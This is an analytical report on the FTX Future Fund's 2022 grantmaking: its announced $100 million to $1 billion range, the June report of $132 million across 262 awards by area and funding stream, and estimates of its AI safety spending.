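# How much the FTX Future Fund committed in 2022, and to which causes

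## The Future Fund and the budget it announced for 2022

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that made grants and investments from February to November 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its aim was based on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder and chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supplied most of its money. The fund's leading staff and donors belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. When the fund opened on 28 February 2022, it planned to give out at least $100 million that year.

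The Future Fund was one arm of the FTX Foundation, which began in February 2021. According to the Effective Altruism Forum, the foundation also ran FTX Climate; FTX Community, which dealt with global poverty, animal welfare and outreach; and a fellowship programme in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters. According to the foundation's own description, preserved in Civic Tech Field Guide's *The FTX Foundation is a philanthropic collective* (2022), Bankman-Fried and other senior people at FTX provided most of its money, while FTX's users and employees gave through a non-profit, FTX Philanthropy Inc. These other activities were small compared with the Future Fund's plans. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* reported at the launch that FTX had so far set aside a little over $18 million for charity, nearly all of it from users' gifts and fees.

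Three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues also made major contributions: Caroline Ellison, co-chief executive of his trading firm Alameda Research; Gary Wang, co-founder and chief technology officer of FTX; and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering.

The FTX Future Fund had a tiny staff for its budget. Its launch announcement named four people: Nick Beckstead, the chief executive; Leopold Aschenbrenner; Ketan Ramakrishnan; and William MacAskill, the Scottish philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. Avital Balwit had joined as a fifth by the end of June. Beckstead had overseen much of the work on global catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy before moving to the FTX Foundation in November 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Nick Beckstead*. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was then the largest longtermist funder. Asked what the new fund would add, its staff replied that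 their work was "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's and that they hoped to launch projects that would not otherwise have happened.

The fund grouped its giving into "areas of interest". At launch these included the safe development of artificial intelligence, catastrophic biological risk, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism. By June it was using ten named areas and a category called Other. The list was not in order of priority, and staff said they disagreed about what that order should be, but they expressed a "more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as those from AI and biology than in economic growth. The fund excluded animal welfare projects unless they made a good case for being among the best ways to improve the long-term future.

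### Commitments, disbursements and investments

Nearly every figure the fund published is a total of commitments, meaning grants and investments it had approved and counted, whether or not it had paid out any money. Disbursements, by contrast, are money that reached recipients. Ordinarily the two totals differ mainly in timing, because foundations eventually pay the grants they approve. The Future Fund did not last long enough to pay all of its grants, and in their resignation letter Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

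One such grant was for Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reported that the fund had approved $158,000 for Kettnaker's fees and living costs at Cambridge. Kettnaker started the course in October 2022. The money had not arrived by November and never came, and Kettnaker left the university on 1 February 2023. The $158,000 therefore counts toward the fund's commitments but not its disbursements.

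The fund pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, but the organisation's trustees rejected the offer after making their own checks. Its director, Max Roser, told Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, that it had received no money and would receive none. A reader of the EA Forum noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which was still on the fund's public list at the end of August 2022, was later missing from it.

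Large grants are often paid in instalments, so even a grant in good standing may be mostly unpaid. Kahn describes one from Building a Stronger Future, a separate family foundation that Bankman-Fried set up with his brother. The foundation promised $5 million to the newsroom ProPublica, paid the first part in February 2022 and scheduled the rest for April 2023 and April 2024. The Future Fund's totals don't include that grant, but they would have counted any Future Fund grant on a similar schedule in full.

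The Future Fund supported for-profit companies as well as charities, and told applicants that it would like equity, a share of the company, in return for backing a profitable business. For example, it invested $1 million in Manifold Markets, a platform where people bet play money on future events. The fund's headline totals combine investments and grants, so they include money that it did not give away.

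The staff explained that the money might come from the non-profit FTX Foundation Inc., from a board member's donor-advised fund (an account at a sponsoring charity, from which the donor recommends gifts) or, for an investment, from some other vehicle. Anyone trying to establish what was actually paid would have to check the financial records of several entities.

The commitments arose in three ways:

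- In regranting, outside people with discretionary budgets recommended grants, which the fund screened and paid for.
- In the open call, anyone could apply between 28 February and 21 March 2022 for $100,000 or more.
- Staff-led grants and investments were those that the fund's own staff found outside the other two streams.

### A floor of $100 million and a ceiling of $1 billion

In its launch announcement, the Future Fund team said it planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022, "and potentially a lot more", depending on how many outstanding opportunities it found. It said it could "in principle" deploy up to $1 billion that year. An archived copy of the fund's own website, in Longterm Wiki's *Announcing the Future Fund*, has the same wording under the date of 28 February.

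The team planned to distribute at least $100 million and attached no condition to that minimum. Any spending above it depended on finding projects good enough to fund.

The $1 billion was the most the fund said it could spend if it found enough opportunities, so the team could have ended the year at $150 million without breaking its word. The tenfold gap between the two figures reflects how little the team knew in advance. It described its main goal for 2022 as "bold and decisive tests" of ways of giving money at scale, and it particularly wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It hoped to learn, among other things, how many such projects existed.

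Both figures relied on the wealth of four donors and their intention to give, not on an endowment already handed over to the fund. Howcroft notes that the fund gave its range "without disclosing its endowment", and the announcement doesn't mention a deposit. With $1 billion in the bank, the fund could have kept paying its grantees after its donors were ruined, at least until creditors claimed the money.

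The floor is also ambiguous. The team promised to "distribute" $100 million, which most readers would take to mean paying it out, but the totals it later published counted commitments. By that measure, the fund passed its floor within about four months, having committed $132 million by June. The commitment totals don't show whether it paid out $100 million.

MacAskill, a member of the team, described the range more loosely than the announcement did. In *EA and the current funding situation*, an essay written in a personal capacity in May, MacAskill (2022) called it "a bold aim of giving between $100mn and $1bn this year" and then supposed, for the sake of argument, that the year would end at $300 million. This is the nearest thing to an insider's central guess, though it was not a budget. MacAskill thought $300 million would be a rapid increase from nothing, and perhaps 30 percent of all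 the money that effective altruists moved that year. It would still be $1.2 billion less than the yearly return on Bankman-Fried's and Wang's assets, which the essay put at 5 percent after inflation. Together, these figures imply a return of $1.5 billion a year and assets of about $30 billion. On those assumptions, giving even the full $1 billion would not have reduced the capital.

### How the press read the range

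Blockworks correctly put the $100 million minimum in its headline and gave $1 billion as a possible upper end for the year, and Kahn and Howcroft later reported the range in much the same way. Other coverage misreported the announcement almost immediately. Invezz's *FTX launches the “Future Fund”, pledges up to $1 billion* (2022) described a "$1 billion fund" from which FTX would invest at least $100 million during the year. Its dates are correct, but it mistakes the upper limit on one year's spending for the size of a fund that already exists or soon will.

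A second version spread the $1 billion over a decade. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), published on the day FTX went bankrupt, reported that FTX had said in March that it would deploy $1 billion through the fund "at a rate of $100 million a year". CoinGape's *FTX's Future Fund Team Quits* (2022) repeated the claim the same day. This version turns the minimum for 2022 into an annual rate and the maximum for 2022 into a lifetime total.

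This version may come from a sentence on the fund's own website, which CryptoGlobe (2022) quoted at the launch. It said Bankman-Fried was hoping to donate "over a billion dollars" to great organisations "over the next few years, and more after that". A reader could easily have merged this hope about his own giving with the fund's range for 2022. This is a guess, but the budget sentences don't mention a multi-year period, so it must have come from elsewhere.

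The $132 million committed by June had already passed the team's stated minimum and was about 13 percent of the most it thought it could deploy. Misreading the budget as a pledge of $1 billion for the year makes that total look like a poor start, while misreading it as a rate of $100 million a year makes it look like overspending.

### Regranting budgets and Bankman-Fried's wealth

The team's actions after the launch, especially the money it reserved for regranting, suggest that it expected to distribute well over its promised minimum. The FTX Future Fund began the regranting programme in February with 21 regrantors, who would typically have budgets of between $250,000 and a few million dollars. In early April it expanded the programme to more than 100 regrantors and lowered the bottom of the budget range to $100,000. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022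 Update*, reported setting aside more than $100 million for this experiment, which was to run for about six months, until the autumn. The fund had thus made as much available for regranting over half a year as the minimum it had promised to distribute through all its funding streams in ten months.

The $100 million set aside for regrantors was the amount the team was prepared to spend. Regrantors recommended grants, and the fund checked each one for possible harm, conflicts of interest and fit with its charitable purpose, usually within 72 hours. Only approved grants entered the fund's totals. Unused budgets expired after six months. By the June update, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had used up their budgets and received new ones. Adding the $100 million to the fund's commitments would count the approved grants twice.

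In Private Wealth's spring 2022 profile, *A 30-Year-Old Crypto Billionaire Wants To Give His Fortune Away*, Bankman-Fried said that he had given away $50 million in 2021 and would donate at least a few hundred million dollars in 2022, and up to $1 billion. That range covers all his giving, not only the Future Fund, so its upper end does not independently confirm the fund's ceiling.

On paper, Bankman-Fried could afford to give $1 billion. Estimates of his fortune during 2022 ranged from a little over $20 billion to $26 billion, so the gift would have been 4 or 5 percent of it. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) gives the $26 billion figure for March. In June he also signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth.

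But most of the fortune was his stake in FTX, as Wang (2022) noted in *Giant crypto exchange founder Sam Bankman-Fried promises to give away* when reporting the pledge. FTX was a private company, and its $32 billion valuation came from a January funding round that raised $400 million. Investors who bought little more than 1 percent of the company had in effect set the price of the rest, and nobody had tested whether Bankman-Fried could sell a large holding at that price. MacAskill's essay put Bankman-Fried's net worth at $24 billion but warned that crypto assets are hard to value, and acknowledged that effective altruism's available funding could shrink by a lot "if FTX crashes". The fund's ability to deploy $1 billion "in principle" depended on the same stake. The fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, by Reynolds's account, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

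## The June 2022 report: $132 million in 262 grants and investments

The fund's first public account of its grantmaking covered 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million. Beckstead and colleagues posted it on the EA Forum on 1 July 2022, four months after the launch. It counted regrants up to mid-June. Effective altruism received the most money, about 26 percent, followed by biorisk with 23 percent and artificial intelligence (AI) with 15 percent. AI had the most awards, 76 of the 262.

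The table below lists the Future Fund's eleven categories, ranked by amount. The fund published the counts and amounts, and the other columns are calculated from those figures by division.

| Area of interest | Awards | Amount | Share of money | Share of awards | Mean size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism | 61 | $34M | 26% | 23% | $560,000 |
| Biorisk and Recovery from Catastrophe | 30 | $30M | 23% | 11% | $1.0M |
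| Artificial Intelligence | 76 | $20M | 15% | 29% | $260,000 |
| Other | 17 | $16M | 12% | 6% | $940,000 |
| Empowering Exceptional People | 18 | $10M | 8% | 7% | $560,000 |
| Epistemic Institutions | 21 | $8M | 6% | 8% | $380,000 |
| Economic Growth | 9 | $7M | 5% | 3% | $780,000 |
| Values and Reflective Processes | 13 | $3M | 2% | 5% | $230,000 |
| Great Power Relations | 6 | $2M | 2% | 2% | $330,000 |
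| Research That Can Help Us Improve | 4 | $1M | 1% | 2% | $250,000 |
| Space Governance | 7 | under $1M | under 1% | 3% | under $140,000 |
| **All areas** | **262** | **$132M** | **100%** | **100%** | **$500,000** |

The average AI award was about a quarter the size of the average biorisk award. Much of the difference comes from very small grants to individuals. Regrantors made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. Twenty such grants would total at most $400,000, or 0.3 percent of the $132 million, but almost 8 percent of the 262 awards. AI's lead in the number of awards therefore reflects how many people the fund supported more than how much it spent on the field.

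### Where the money went in each stream

Regranting produced 168 awards worth about $31 million, or 64 percent of the awards and 23 percent of the money. The open call produced 69 awards and about a fifth of the money. The fund's staff found the other 25 awards, which were worth about $73 million, or 55 percent of the money committed.

Beckstead and colleagues give the open call's total as $26 million in their summary and $27 million in their detailed section. The higher figure fits the rest of the report better. With the lower one, the three funding streams ($31 million, $26 million and $73 million) add up to $130 million, and rounding to the nearest million can't explain the gap between that and the reported total of $132 million. The open call's amounts by area also add up to at least $27 million, so the percentages here use $27 million.

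| Area of interest | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism | 41 awards, $7M | 10 awards, $3M | 10 awards, $24M |
| Biorisk and Recovery from Catastrophe | 11 awards, $1M | 16 awards, $12M | 3 awards, $18M |
| Artificial Intelligence | 60 awards, $11M | 15 awards, $5M | 1 award, $5M |
| Other | 12 awards, under $1M | 4 awards, $1M | 1 award, $15M |
| Empowering Exceptional People | 10 awards, $3M | 5 awards, $2M | 3 awards, $5M |
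| Epistemic Institutions | 12 awards, $4M | 9 awards, $3M | none |
| Economic Growth | 5 awards, $5M | 1 award, under $1M | 3 awards, $2M |
| Values and Reflective Processes | 7 awards, $1M | 3 awards, under $1M | 3 awards, $2M |
| Great Power Relations | 3 awards, under $1M | 3 awards, $1M | none |
| Research That Can Help Us Improve | 2 awards, under $1M | 1 award, under $1M | 1 award, $1M |
| Space Governance | 5 awards, under $1M | 2 awards, under $1M | none |
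| **All areas** | **168 awards, $31M** | **69 awards, $27M** | **25 awards, $73M** |

AI received about 35 percent of the regranted money, 19 percent of the open call money and 7 percent of the staff-led money. For biorisk, the shares were about 3, 44 and 25 percent, respectively. The fund's overall figure of 15 percent for AI is an average of its three shares, with more than half the weight on the staff-led money.

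Without the staff-led awards, AI would rank first by money as well as by number of awards. The Future Fund committed about $58 million through regranting and the open call combined, of which roughly $16 million went to AI, $13 million to biorisk and $10 million to effective altruism.

### Who decided the split between areas

The fund did not announce budgets for individual areas. In its launch post, it said it had no programme officers dedicated to particular areas and was keeping a broad focus for now. The team did not know how many good projects it would find by looking deeper into each area, and wanted to explore before specialising. The shares in the June report therefore came from many separate decisions, made by different people in each stream.

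Regrantors had to come up with their own grants. Under the Future Fund's rules, the staff who screened their recommendations were less likely to approve money for organisations that EA funders already supported, because they mainly wanted regrantors to fund new things. The rules encouraged regrantors to start new projects and bring in talented people from their own networks. Most regrantors had budgets near the lower end of the programme's range, so few could have made a multimillion-dollar award.

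Because of these rules, regrants were small and established organisations got their money from the staff instead. Regrantors could work in any area, so the rules don't explain why so much went to AI. Many regrantors probably knew the AI safety field well, and it had plenty of students and early-career researchers whom a small grant could help. A single $5 million grant to Ought, the maker of an AI research assistant, was also presumably nearly half of the regranted AI money. The fund kept its list of regrantors private, so outsiders cannot compare the grants with the regrantors' own fields.

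Regrantors also had some reason to choose projects the staff would like. The fund paid them according to the volume and quality of their grantmaking, and part of the payment depended on whether the fund later supported the projects they had started. Beckstead and colleagues estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the regrants, by value, without giving the regrantor's judgement much extra weight. The 35 percent for AI is therefore not evidence that the staff disagreed with the regrantors about the field.

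In the open call, applicants proposed their own ideas. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69, or 4 percent. First reviewers gave about a fifth of the applications a score of at least 6 out of 10, and the fund accepted 18 percent of that group, or about 61 if the total is taken as 1,700. Beckstead wrote for the Future Fund in May that two people had reviewed every application and that the fund had also consulted at least two specialists on most of the successful ones. Beckstead also wrote that the fund often consulted more than a dozen outside advisers and had received a lot of help, especially from Open Philanthropy's staff.

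The open call's 44 percent for biorisk could mean that biosecurity researchers sent in many proposals, or that reviewers liked the ones they sent. Beckstead and colleagues didn't publish the number of applications by area, which would help show which explanation is right. They did report that the call had introduced them to biosecurity projects they might not otherwise have considered, as they had hoped, but that it had done this less well in other areas.

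They had also hoped to attract founders from neighbouring fields, such as technology entrepreneurs interested in existential risk, but most of the applications that interested them came from effective altruists or people already working in the fund's areas. One reader, posting as Locke_USA, objected that three weeks was probably too short for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a fundable idea. If so, the open call's mix of areas partly reflects who could write a proposal quickly.

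The staff-led stream relied least on outsiders. A third of its money went to effective altruism, a quarter to biorisk, and a fifth to a single award in the "Other" category. None went to epistemic institutions, relations between great powers, or space governance.

The Future Fund made 237 of its 262 awards through regranting or the open call, so by number of awards it was as decentralised as it had promised to be. But regrantors initiated less than a quarter of the spending. The fund's staff found the projects that received 55 percent of the money, and they also picked the winners of the open call, which accounted for another fifth.

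The 7 percent that the staff gave to AI is weak evidence about their priorities, because it comes from one $5 million award. A second award of the same size would have raised the figure to about 13 percent. The staff may also have left much of the field to regrantors, who were already funding it heavily, though the staff did not say so. AI and biorisk both received far more money than economic growth, as the staff's comments at the launch had suggested.

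Effective altruism's first-place ranking is harder to reconcile with the staff's earlier public statements. In the May post, Beckstead responded to complaints about free spending within the movement by writing that the fund had "not actually done much community-building funding" and that what it had done was very recent. Weeks later, the fund reported 61 awards worth $34 million under Effective Altruism, including $24 million chosen by staff. The fund may have committed much of the money in those weeks, or Beckstead may have meant something narrower by community building than the category covered. The June tables don't date the awards, so they don't show which explanation is right.

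### How a few large awards shaped the totals

Forty-one of the 262 awards (16 percent) were for $500,000 or more, and they accounted for $109 million of the $132 million (83 percent).

| Size of award | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led | All streams | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 110 awards, $2M | 6 awards, under $1M | 3 awards, under $1M | 119 awards, $2M | 2% |
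| $50,000 to $500,000 | 47 awards, $7M | 49 awards, $12M | 6 awards, $2M | 102 awards, $20M | 15% |
| $500,000 or more | 11 awards, $23M | 14 awards, $15M | 16 awards, $71M | 41 awards, $109M | 83% |

Sixteen staff-led awards came to $71 million, more than half of the money the fund had committed. The 119 awards under $50,000 made up 45 percent of all awards but less than 2 percent of the money. The average award was about $500,000, but very few were near that size, and the median was somewhere between $50,000 and about $220,000.

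Regranting money was also concentrated in a few large grants, although the fund had designed the programme to spread decisions widely. Eleven of the 168 regrants made up about three-quarters of the total, while 110 were under $50,000. Award sizes were most even in the open call, where 49 of the 69 awards were in the middle band.

Because so much of the money went to so few awards, an area's share can depend on one or two decisions. The three largest awards, all staff-led, were $15 million to the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and a $10 million investment in the vaccine company HelixNano. Based on their sizes, Longview's is the only staff-led award in the table's Other category, and the other two fit only under Effective Altruism and Biorisk, respectively.

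Together the three total about $39 million. Without them, the total falls to $93 million, and AI's unchanged $20 million rises from 15 percent of it to 21.5 percent. Effective altruism drops from $34 million to $20 million and biorisk from $30 million to $20 million, so the three largest areas are equal after rounding. The "Other" category falls from $16 million to $1 million.

The three awards were real commitments and belong in the fund's total. The calculation matters for judging whether the fund generally preferred effective altruism and biorisk to AI. The ranking by money is poor evidence that it did, because two of the 262 awards account for both areas' entire lead over AI.

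### Rounding, labels and missing grants

The team rounded amounts to the nearest million. This makes little difference for large areas such as AI, whose true share of the money lies between about 14.7 and 15.6 percent, but it matters more for small amounts. The $1 million that regrantors gave to biorisk could be anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million, or between about 1.6 and 4.9 percent of regranted money. Rounding also explains why some rows don't add up exactly. For example, the AI amounts in the three streams sum to $21 million, while the overall table lists $20 million.

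The counts for each area add up to exactly 262, so each award appears under only one area. Many could have gone under more than one. Regrantors gave $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists for work on both skilled immigration and AI policy, and $25,000 to J. Peter Scoblic for forecasting questions about nuclear war. A summer programme that taught machine learning safety to students could count as AI, community building or support for talented people. The largest such award was $15 million to Longview, which was to pass the money on through its own grants for global priorities research, nuclear weapons policy and other longtermist causes. That award is listed under Other, which does not show which causes eventually benefited.

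Some awards were also upper limits. Beckstead and colleagues list "up to" $490,000 for that summer programme and "up to" $250,000 for AI Impacts, which was repeating a survey of AI researchers. They don't explain whether the tables count the maximum or a lower expected cost. The tables also don't separate grants from investments, although HelixNano's $10 million alone is about 8 percent of the total.

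The $132 million excludes about $25 million in grants that the fund was likely to make soon but had not yet settled. Including them would bring the total to $157 million. The team did not break the $25 million down by area, so the June shares were provisional. The pending amount was larger than the whole AI total. AI's share of the $157 million would be 13 percent if none of the pending money went to AI and 29 percent if all of it did, though neither extreme is likely.

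The total also leaves out the FTX Foundation's gifts outside the Future Fund. To find how much Bankman-Fried and his colleagues gave to a cause in the first half of 2022, a reader would have to add those gifts.

The tables are difficult to check against individual awards. With the report, the fund published two web pages of its "public grants so far", wording that suggests some awards were not public. The labels on those pages were also incomplete. In September 2022 a reader, Vipul Naik, commented on the launch post that a grant to Michael Robkin was on the main list but disappeared when visitors filtered the list by stream. The June report had named the grant as one of the open call's biosecurity grants.

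### What the fund planned to do next

The team was most enthusiastic about regranting. It thought most regrants were opportunities it would otherwise have missed, and that they were about as good as its other grants. They also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. The team planned to review the programme in the autumn and probably continue it in some form.

That comparison of staff time is less favourable to regranting than it looks, because regrantors did much of the work themselves. Commenting on Beckstead and colleagues' report, Dominik Peters asked about a related estimate that the fund's other activities produced more than twice as much value per unit of time as the open call. He wanted to know whether it included the hours regrantors had spent. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that a fair comparison would be hard, since an open call probably takes more of applicants'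 time too. Regranting may still have been a good use of money, but it may have saved less effort overall than it saved the fund's staff.

More regranting would probably have moved the fund's money towards AI. Regrantors had used about $31 million of the $100 million or more set aside for the programme. If they had committed the remaining $69 million in the same proportions, about $24 million more would have gone to AI and about $2 million more to biorisk. AI's share of the fund's total would have risen from 15 to about 22 percent, and biorisk's would have fallen from 23 to about 16 percent. This is only an illustration, since the many regrantors who had not yet made a grant might have had different interests from the active ones.

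The fund did not plan to hold another open call in the next couple of months. It had spent about twice as long on the first as it had hoped, much of it debating borderline applications, and had received fewer new projects from new founders than it wanted. The decision could affect biosecurity most, since 16 of its 30 awards had come through the call, compared with 15 of AI's 76.

The team planned to continue staff-led grantmaking in the background but give most of its attention to new methods, particularly prizes and recruiting founders for projects the fund wanted to see. It thought the staff-led grants were good, but that other funders would largely have supported the best of them anyway, and it did not expect the approach to scale much. It had drafted some prizes and begun recruiting for a start-up of its own. These methods would have given the staff more say over which areas received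 money, because they would have chosen the prize topics and the projects.

The team also wanted effective altruists to propose work that was "less meta and more object-level", meaning direct work on problems rather than on the movement. Effective altruism was the fund's largest area at the time, so following this preference would probably have reduced that area's share of the funding. The fund was still developing a standard process for estimating cost-effectiveness, so it had allocated the first $132 million without one.

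## AI safety: $20 million by June, about $32 million by August

Two awards of about $5 million each made up half of the $20 million that the Future Fund had committed to AI by mid-June 2022. Ought received one through a regrantor, for its research assistant Elicit. The fund's own staff chose the other recipient, which Beckstead and colleagues did not name. The remaining 74 awards totaled about $10 million, an average of about $135,000 each.

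### What the money bought

Most of the traceable money paid for technical research or for training people to do it. Much of the research concerned alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The fund's public list, as it stood in late July 2022, included about 30 awards whose descriptions centre on AI safety, worth about $12 million. These were the largest:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
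|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5M | Building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell University | $1.5M | Alignment theory in the mathematics department |
| Anca Dragan, UC Berkeley | $800,000 | Algorithms that learn what people value |
| Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley | $600,000 | Risks of deception and persuasion by language models |
| ML Safety Scholars | up to $490,000 | Nine-week summer course for up to 100 students |
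| Gabriel Recchia, University of Cambridge | $380,000 | Models that find flaws in other models' arguments |
| Olle Häggström, Chalmers University of Technology | $380,000 | Research and policy work on existential risk and AI |
| Brian Christian, author | $300,000 | A book on human values and AI alignment |
| AI Safety Camp | $290,000 | Directors' salaries and the costs of a camp |
| Daniel Brown, University of Utah | $280,000 | Checking whether an AI system's values match a person's |
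| Modeling Transformative AI Risks | $272,000 | A quantitative model of AI risk |
| AI Impacts | up to $250,000 | Repeating a 2016 survey of AI experts |
| Inverse scaling prize | $250,000 | Finding tasks at which larger language models do worse |

Beckstead and colleagues justified the Ought grant as alignment research. Ought was working on "process-based" systems, which let people supervise the steps an AI takes to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. That could matter when people can't easily check an AI's answers. Recchia's project addressed a similar problem. It would train versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to point out flaws in other models' arguments, then test whether this helped non-experts judge the arguments correctly.

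Most of the open call's AI money appears to have gone to academics. The two Levines, Dragan, Recchia, Brown and Claudia Shi received $3.7 million in total, including $100,000 for Shi, a doctoral student at Columbia, for research assistants. None of their grants was a regrant, and the staff-led stream made only one AI award, of about $5 million, so the grants almost certainly came through the open call and would make up roughly three-quarters of the $5 million it gave to AI. Beckstead and colleagues singled out Lionel Levine's grant as one they might not have considered without the open call.

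Six awards totalling $625,000 paid for seven competitions, including the inverse scaling prize. The fund gave $155,000 for training AI systems with human feedback in the video game Minecraft, and $100,000 for school and college students to work on "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to reveal what it knows. It also gave $50,000 for a contest to detect trojans, which are hidden conditions that make a neural network suddenly change its behaviour, $40,000 for two contests to produce public explanations of AI risk, and $30,000 for papers on making computer vision harder to fool.

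Most grants to individuals were small and short-term. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for three months of AI safety research, Andi Peng received $42,600 for four months of salary and computing, and David Xu received $50,000 for six months. Across all its areas, the fund made more than 30 regrants of $1,450 to $175,000 for training or career changes, in addition to the summer grants to students.

Very little of the listed money went to AI policy. The only listed award solely for AI policy was $35,000 for a retreat on governing AI, although Häggström's grant and the Federation of American Scientists' $1 million partly covered it. About 45 of the 76 AI awards, worth about $8 million in total, were missing from the July list, so the full share for policy could be different. Most of that $8 million was in the unidentified staff-led award.

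### The unidentified award and the Center for AI Safety

The only other $5 million award on the July list was a staff-led grant to the Atlas Fellowship for scholarships and a summer programme for high-school students. It fits the Empowering Exceptional People category, where the staff had made three awards totalling $5 million.

The most plausible candidate for the AI award is the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. In October 2023 FTX's new management asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena to obtain the center's records. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that, according to the motion, FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to the center in 2022. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) quoted the filing as saying the transfers took place between May and September.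 FTX also complained that the center had refused to account for the money voluntarily.

The center's tax return is consistent with FTX's figure. Cause IQ, a database of non-profit finances, lists $6,658,500 in grants and contributions to the center for 2022. If FTX's figure is right, nearly all of the center's income that year came from FTX.

Cause IQ also lists a $5.16 million grant to the center from Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors. If the center counted that grant as 2022 income, no more than about $1.5 million of that year's contributions could have come from FTX. But *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a Grantable funding profile based on tax filings, lists Good Ventures' grants to the center, $9.2 million in all, under 2023, which leaves room in the 2022 total for FTX's $6.5 million. Neither database shows who the 2022 donors were.

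The center therefore probably received about $6.5 million from FTX. Without the center's account of the transfers or the Future Fund's internal records, it is only a reasonable guess that this included the missing award. Payments starting in May would fit an award that the fund had counted by mid-June, and $5 million plus some smaller grants could add up to $6.5 million. But the news reports on the motion don't identify which FTX entity or grant programme paid, and the center was not on the July list.

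### McAleese's estimate of $32 million

In an overview of AI safety funding since 2014, Stephen McAleese added up the AI safety awards in the Future Fund's grants database and estimated that the fund gave the field about $32 million from February to August 2022. The overview defines AI safety as research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and excludes work on privacy, fairness, disinformation and jobs.

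McAleese ended the count at 1 August because FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August. American bankruptcy law makes it easier to recover payments made in the 90 days before a filing. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a grantee's essay on the blog Aceso Under Glass, noted that the estate could still pursue older payments for two years.

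The cut-off solves only part of the problem, because it uses the dates in the grants database, while the 90-day period depends on when money moved. A grant approved in July and paid in September would meet McAleese's cut-off and still be easy for the estate to reclaim. A grant approved in May with several instalments might have been mostly unpaid in November. McAleese acknowledged that the figure could be too high if the fund had left many of its grants unfulfilled.

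At least some AI researchers lost money they were expecting. Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse, and through that call recommended $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research at the University of Maryland on how neural networks generalize. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had received $1.25 million, a grant that was also missing from the July list. It set the money aside after the bankruptcy and returned it to FTX's estate in 2024, less legal and administrative expenses, according to the center's *Funding from FTX*.

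The $32 million is therefore best read as an estimate of commitments, but it is hard to reconcile with the July list, on which AI safety awards total only about $12 million. McAleese probably used a later and fuller version of the database, and may have counted some awards that the fund had filed under other areas. The apparent rise of $12 million between mid-June and August could come partly from new grants and partly from a different definition of AI safety. New grants alone could plausibly explain the rise, since the fund had about $25 million in awards pending in June.

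DeepLearning.AI's *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (2022), summarising reporting by *The New York Times*, said the Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety, including $6 million for projects on the safety of large language models. Ought's grant could account for most of that $6 million. The article's total of more than $530 million for FTX's support of AI groups includes FTX's $500 million investment in the AI company Anthropic, which was not Future Fund money. The $30 million figure is similar to McAleese's estimate but supports it only weakly, because the journalists may have relied on the same public database.

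### A narrow share and a broader one

The 15 percent share for AI in the June report covers only the awards that the fund filed under Artificial Intelligence. The advantage of this narrow definition is that the fund applied the label itself and put each award in only one area.

It also leaves out money that partly served AI safety. The Future Fund gave $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which ran conferences, an office for effective altruist organisations, and LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. This was a staff-led award, and the only staff-led award counted under AI was larger, so it must have been counted under another area. The Future Fund also gave $3.9 million to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that often supports individual researchers. By McAleese's figures, about half of the $20 million the Long-Term Future Fund had granted since 2017 related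 to AI safety.

A broader definition can also include the full amount of any award not labeled as AI if a substantial part of the recipient's work was on AI safety or AI policy. Adding the awards to Lightcone, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Federation of American Scientists on this basis brings the total to about $27 million, or 20 percent of the $132 million.

| Inclusion rule | Amount | Share of $132M |
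|---|---|---|
| AI label only | $20M | 15% |
| AI label plus half of the three mixed awards | $23M | 18% |
| AI label plus all of the three mixed awards | $27M | 20% |

The 20 percent is probably too high, because all three recipients also spent money on other things. Two of the additions are also uncertain. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant was not on the July list, so the June total may not include it, and without it the broader share is 17 percent. The Future Fund may already have counted the Federation of American Scientists' grant under AI, in which case adding it counts $1 million twice.

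The forecasting grants are harder to classify. The fund gave $2 million to the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting and $700,000 to Sage, another forecasting project, to make predictions on topics relevant to the long-term future or to important research. Some of these predictions would probably have concerned AI, but the grant descriptions don't mention it, so the table leaves out both grants. Including them would raise the broader share to about 22 percent.

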